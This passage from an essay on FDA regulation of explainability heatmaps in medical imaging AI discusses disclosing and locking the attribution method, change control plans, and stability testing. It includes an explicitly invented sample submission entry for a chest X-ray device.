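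Disclosure doesn't improve the maps, however. The FDA cautions in the draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. Few radiologists would know what to do with the fact that a device keeps negative gradients. The record is mainly useful to reviewers and to engineers who need to reproduce a map.

Requiring the manufacturer to keep using the attribution method it disclosed goes further than requiring disclosure alone. This rule would prevent the change that Elangovan and Ting worry about, a switch from Grad-CAM to LayerCAM after clearance. But even a clear improvement to the maps would require new evidence, and a manufacturer might put off correcting a known fault to avoid the work.

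Prescribing one method for every device would make results easier to compare. Reviewers would get to know its faults, and developers couldn't try several methods and submit the one with the best score. But the method would suit some networks badly, as Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad each did in Repetto and colleagues' skin lesion tests. The same method can also work differently across networks, because the grid at the last convolutional layer is coarser in some than in others.

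Under the position paper's advice to regulators, each developer would specify its own attribution method. The heading for that advice, "Regulatory Frameworks Must Fix Attribution Methods Before Certification", could be mistaken for a call to prescribe one method.

The scientific case for requiring several methods is strongest when a manufacturer makes a claim about the *model*, such as "this network's explanations are stable", and weakest when the claim covers only the device's own maps. Elangovan and Ting do not include this requirement in their specific demands for submissions, but in their conclusion they encourage regulators to evaluate how sensitive results are to the attribution operator and to prioritise networks that are less sensitive. Regulators who followed this advice would favour DenseNet201 over InceptionV3 even for a device that showed only LayerCAM maps.

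The evidence fits a rule that depends on what the manufacturer shows and claims. A device that shows no attribution maps would need no entry. If a device does show them, the manufacturer should disclose the full operator and put it under change control. The manufacturer should have to test several methods only if it makes a general claim about the network. This approach combines the second and third rules and applies the fifth only to such general claims.

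### Changing the operator after approval

Elangovan and Ting cite the FDA's requirements for locking algorithms as a precedent for fixing the attribution method. Change control plans are a better model because they allow planned changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an authorised plan doesn't have to submit a new marketing application for each change the plan covers, though other changes can still require one.

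A manufacturer that expects to replace Grad-CAM with LayerCAM could follow the three parts of a plan that FDA recommends:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists every setting of the current operator and the proposed one, and states that the network's weights will stay the same.
2. **Modification protocol.** It specifies the test images, the measures and the pass marks, and says what will happen if the new maps fail. The simplest answer is that the device keeps the old ones.
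3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefit of finer detail against the risk that radiologists will take a sharper highlight as a sign of a more certain diagnosis.

FDA might not accept this change in a plan, and its decision may depend on how much clinicians rely on the map. But manufacturers could propose it without a new regulatory process.

The plan also has to separate changes that affect the maps from those that don't. An easy way to do this is to store the maps for, say, 100 reference X-rays at approval and recompute them after every software update. Most attribution methods are deterministic, so if neither the network nor the operator has changed, the new maps should match the stored ones except for rounding errors. LIME would need a fixed random seed. The same check at installation would show whether a hospital's system draws the maps the manufacturer tested.

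| What changed | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| Software library, with the same reference maps | Record the new version |
| Software library, with different reference maps | Restore the old setting, or treat this as a new operator |
| Network weights, with the same operator | Compare the maps from before and after, disease by disease |
| Operator, with the same weights | Repeat the tests that the old operator passed |
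| A display setting at one hospital | Allow it only within the range already tested |

A new attribution method needs different tests from a new network. If only the method changes, the old and new maps may well differ because the two methods measure different things, so a low IoU between the maps doesn't show that anything is wrong. The manufacturer should instead check whether the new maps are stable under small input changes, faithful to the model, and understandable to clinicians.

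Monitoring after approval may be the hardest part of the proposal to enforce. FDA's draft says the agency generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route. Even with such a plan, changes in the maps that don't affect the diagnoses might go unnoticed unless the manufacturer tracked the maps separately.

### A sample entry

FDA's standard for describing a model suggests that an entry for an attribution operator should let a competent engineer who has the network reproduce the maps. The following shows what an entry might look like for a device that flags four lung diseases on chest X-rays. The device and all its details and results are invented.

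| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | DenseNet121, version 2.1, with a checksum that identifies the exact weights |
| Input | 224 by 224 pixels, after the same preprocessing as for the diagnosis |
| Attribution method | Grad-CAM, original formula, with negative gradients kept |
| Layer | Last ReLU before the feature maps are averaged, seven by seven cells |
| Target class | The disease named in the alert, using its raw score before conversion to a probability |
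| Baseline | None, because Grad-CAM doesn't use one |
| Resizing | Bilinear, to the size of the input |
| Normalisation | Each map divided by its own maximum |
| Display threshold | Values below 0.4 are transparent |
| Software | In-house heatmap module 1.4.2, with the versions of all the libraries it uses |
| User control | Clinicians can turn the map off but can't change any other setting |
| What the stability test varied | Network weights, from version 2.0 to version 2.1 |
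| Test images | 1,200 X-rays from three hospitals that supplied no training data, correctly diagnosed by both versions. Results for wrong diagnoses are in a separate table |
| Stability measure | IoU of the brightest tenth of each map, corrected for chance |
| Pass mark, set in advance | The whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.50 for each disease |
| Area highlighted on the screen | Median of 14% of the image before the update and 15% after |
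| Faithfulness check | Masking the brightest tenth lowers the disease score by more than half in 81% of X-rays. Masking a random region of the same size does so in 9% |

The software divides each map by its own maximum, so a weak map looks just as bright as a strong one. Users should know that brightness doesn't show how confident the model is. The stability test always keeps a tenth of the map, but the display uses a different threshold. A highlight could therefore grow on the screen without affecting the stability score, so the entry also reports the highlighted area.

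The results by disease use the previous section's correction for chance:

| Disease | X-rays | IoU | Chance level | Corrected score (95% interval) | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 400 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.67 (0.65–0.69) | Yes |
| Tuberculosis | 60 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.62 (0.57–0.68) | Yes |
| Lung opacity | 500 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | Yes |
| COVID-19 | 240 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.40 (0.37–0.42) | No |

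The average over all the X-rays is 0.62, which would have passed. For COVID-19, the manufacturer would have to find out whether the new network had started to use better evidence or to rely on something like a hospital's label. If the manufacturer couldn't explain the change, it could turn off the map for COVID-19 and leave the other three on.

A general claim about the network would need a table for each additional attribution method. The current entry supports only claims such as "the device's Grad-CAM maps for three of four diseases changed little between versions 2.0 and 2.1".

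### Frozen methods, small firms and official heatmaps

One objection is that the rule would keep weak methods in use. Once FDA has cleared several devices with Grad-CAM, a new manufacturer may copy them to avoid extra questions, especially on the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on sale. This could happen without a formal rule, but a rule that made every change expensive would make it more likely. Regulators can reduce the problem by specifying which items the entry must cover while leaving the answers to manufacturers, and by letting manufacturers plan replacements in advance. They can't eliminate it, because retesting always costs money.

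The burden on small firms depends mostly on which rule regulators choose. A firm that already ships a heatmap should know its settings, so disclosing them takes a few pages. The stability test needs fewer images than one might expect. In the position paper's experiment, the IoU of individual X-rays had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to about 0.17. The number of images needed to estimate the average to within $\pm 0.05$, with 95% confidence, is

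$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{0.05}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.17}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 45$$

So about 45 X-rays per disease would be enough, if they represent the patients well. FDA suggests in the draft that clinical validation at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, so many firms would already have these images.

Running extra attribution methods takes little computing time. Occlusion with a 32-pixel patch that moves 16 pixels at a time needs 169 runs of the network for each 224-pixel image. For 1,200 X-rays and two versions of the network, that makes about 400,000 runs, which would take less than 15 minutes at 500 runs per second. The larger burdens are the staff time needed to document and defend the results, and any delay while a reviewer asks about a method that the device doesn't use. A new reader study would cost far more, so regulators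 should ask for one only when a change to the maps could plausibly affect diagnoses.

Industry groups are likely to focus on delay. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The comments aren't about heatmaps, but if this approach were applied to them, a map that a specialist can ignore would need less evidence than one that helps decide which patients a doctor sees first.

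The objection that regulators would lend official weight to heatmaps is harder to answer. If an approved label includes a stability score of 0.67, doctors may take it as the FDA's endorsement of the map, or even of the diagnosis. The critics of explainable AI discussed earlier would rather regulators focus on clinical trials. One remedy is to keep the score in the technical part of the submission, where reviewers and engineers can use it, and to tell clinicians in plain words what the map can't show. The full entry could still be public, as long as it isn't part of the instructions doctors read.

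A pass mark for stability could also push developers towards methods that hardly depend on the model, because the maps those methods produce pass most easily. Regulators who set a pass mark therefore need to require a faithfulness check as well, like the one in the sample entry.

FDA can still address some of this before it finalises the draft guidance. When it published the draft, it asked what information about AI devices users should get and how manufacturers should deliver it. The comment period ended in April 2025, but FDA accepts comments on any guidance at any time. The draft already recommends that labelling explain visualisations, and FDA could make a small addition to that recommendation. It could ask manufacturers to name, in the submission, the attribution method used for any heatmap and to state what they will do if that method changes.
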